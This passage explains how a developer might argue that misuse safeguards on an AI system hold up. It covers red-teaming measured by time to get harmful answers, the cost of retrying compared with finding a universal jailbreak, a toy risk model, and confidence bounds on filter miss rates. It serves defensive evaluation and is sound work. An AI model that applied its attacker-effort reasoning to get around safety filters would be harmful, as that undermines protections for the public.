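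In the example, red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer mainly measures how long each person needs to get a given number answered. The red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their totals whenever the service would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

A filter could have the same 1% miss rate on a fixed list of test prompts against two kinds of attacker, one who retries each request until it gets through and one who finds a universal jailbreak. The time they need can differ greatly. Suppose an attacker needs 200 answers, each try takes a minute, and 1% of tries succeed independently. Retrying would take about 20,000 minutes, or about 42 eight-hour days. An attacker who spends 40 hours finding a universal jailbreak needs only five such days, plus a few hours to send the requests.

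The developer then feeds the times into a model of risk:

risk per year = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a success, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards enter through p(t). If r answers would take r/Q days without safeguards and evading the safeguards adds E(r) days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after r/Q + E(r) days. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the assistant gives the part that the developer has added.

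For example, suppose 50 people a year attempt a project that takes 20 days with an unguarded assistant, and a tenth of those who finish succeed. If 40% persist for 20 days, two people succeed each year. If safeguards add 60 days and only 4% persist for all 80, one person succeeds every five years. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to defend. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and much of the evidence in their safety case is expert judgement.

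Clymer and colleagues also plan for the filter to fail. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working altogether. With the parameters they chose, risk takes three months to reach the threshold, so a developer who can repair the system or restrict access within one month stays below it. They acknowledge that this reasoning fails if an attacker needs only a few answers or a few days, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. The reply that severe harm takes many steps doesn't help with those threats either.

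One supporting claim in the example is that the safeguards will stay in place throughout. The evidence for this is the developer's own procedures and the low likelihood that an outsider would remove the safeguards. Anthropic's gap came from inside the company, so a real safety case would also need evidence that the filter covers every route.

In such an argument, a miss rate with an upper confidence limit supports one claim, that the filter stops most harmful requests of the kinds tested. AUC supports only the weaker claim that the scores rank those requests well. Clymer and colleagues describe the exercise as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification", with red-teamers continuing to search after launch.

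Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to handle doubt about a test's assumptions, which treats the system as failing whenever an assumption is false. Suppose a test gives 99% confidence that a filter's miss rate is below 1% if the test cases resemble real attacks, and the developer is 80% sure that they do. Multiplying the two figures as probabilities gives the developer about 79% confidence in that bound. Testing more cases from the same source could never raise that confidence above 80%.
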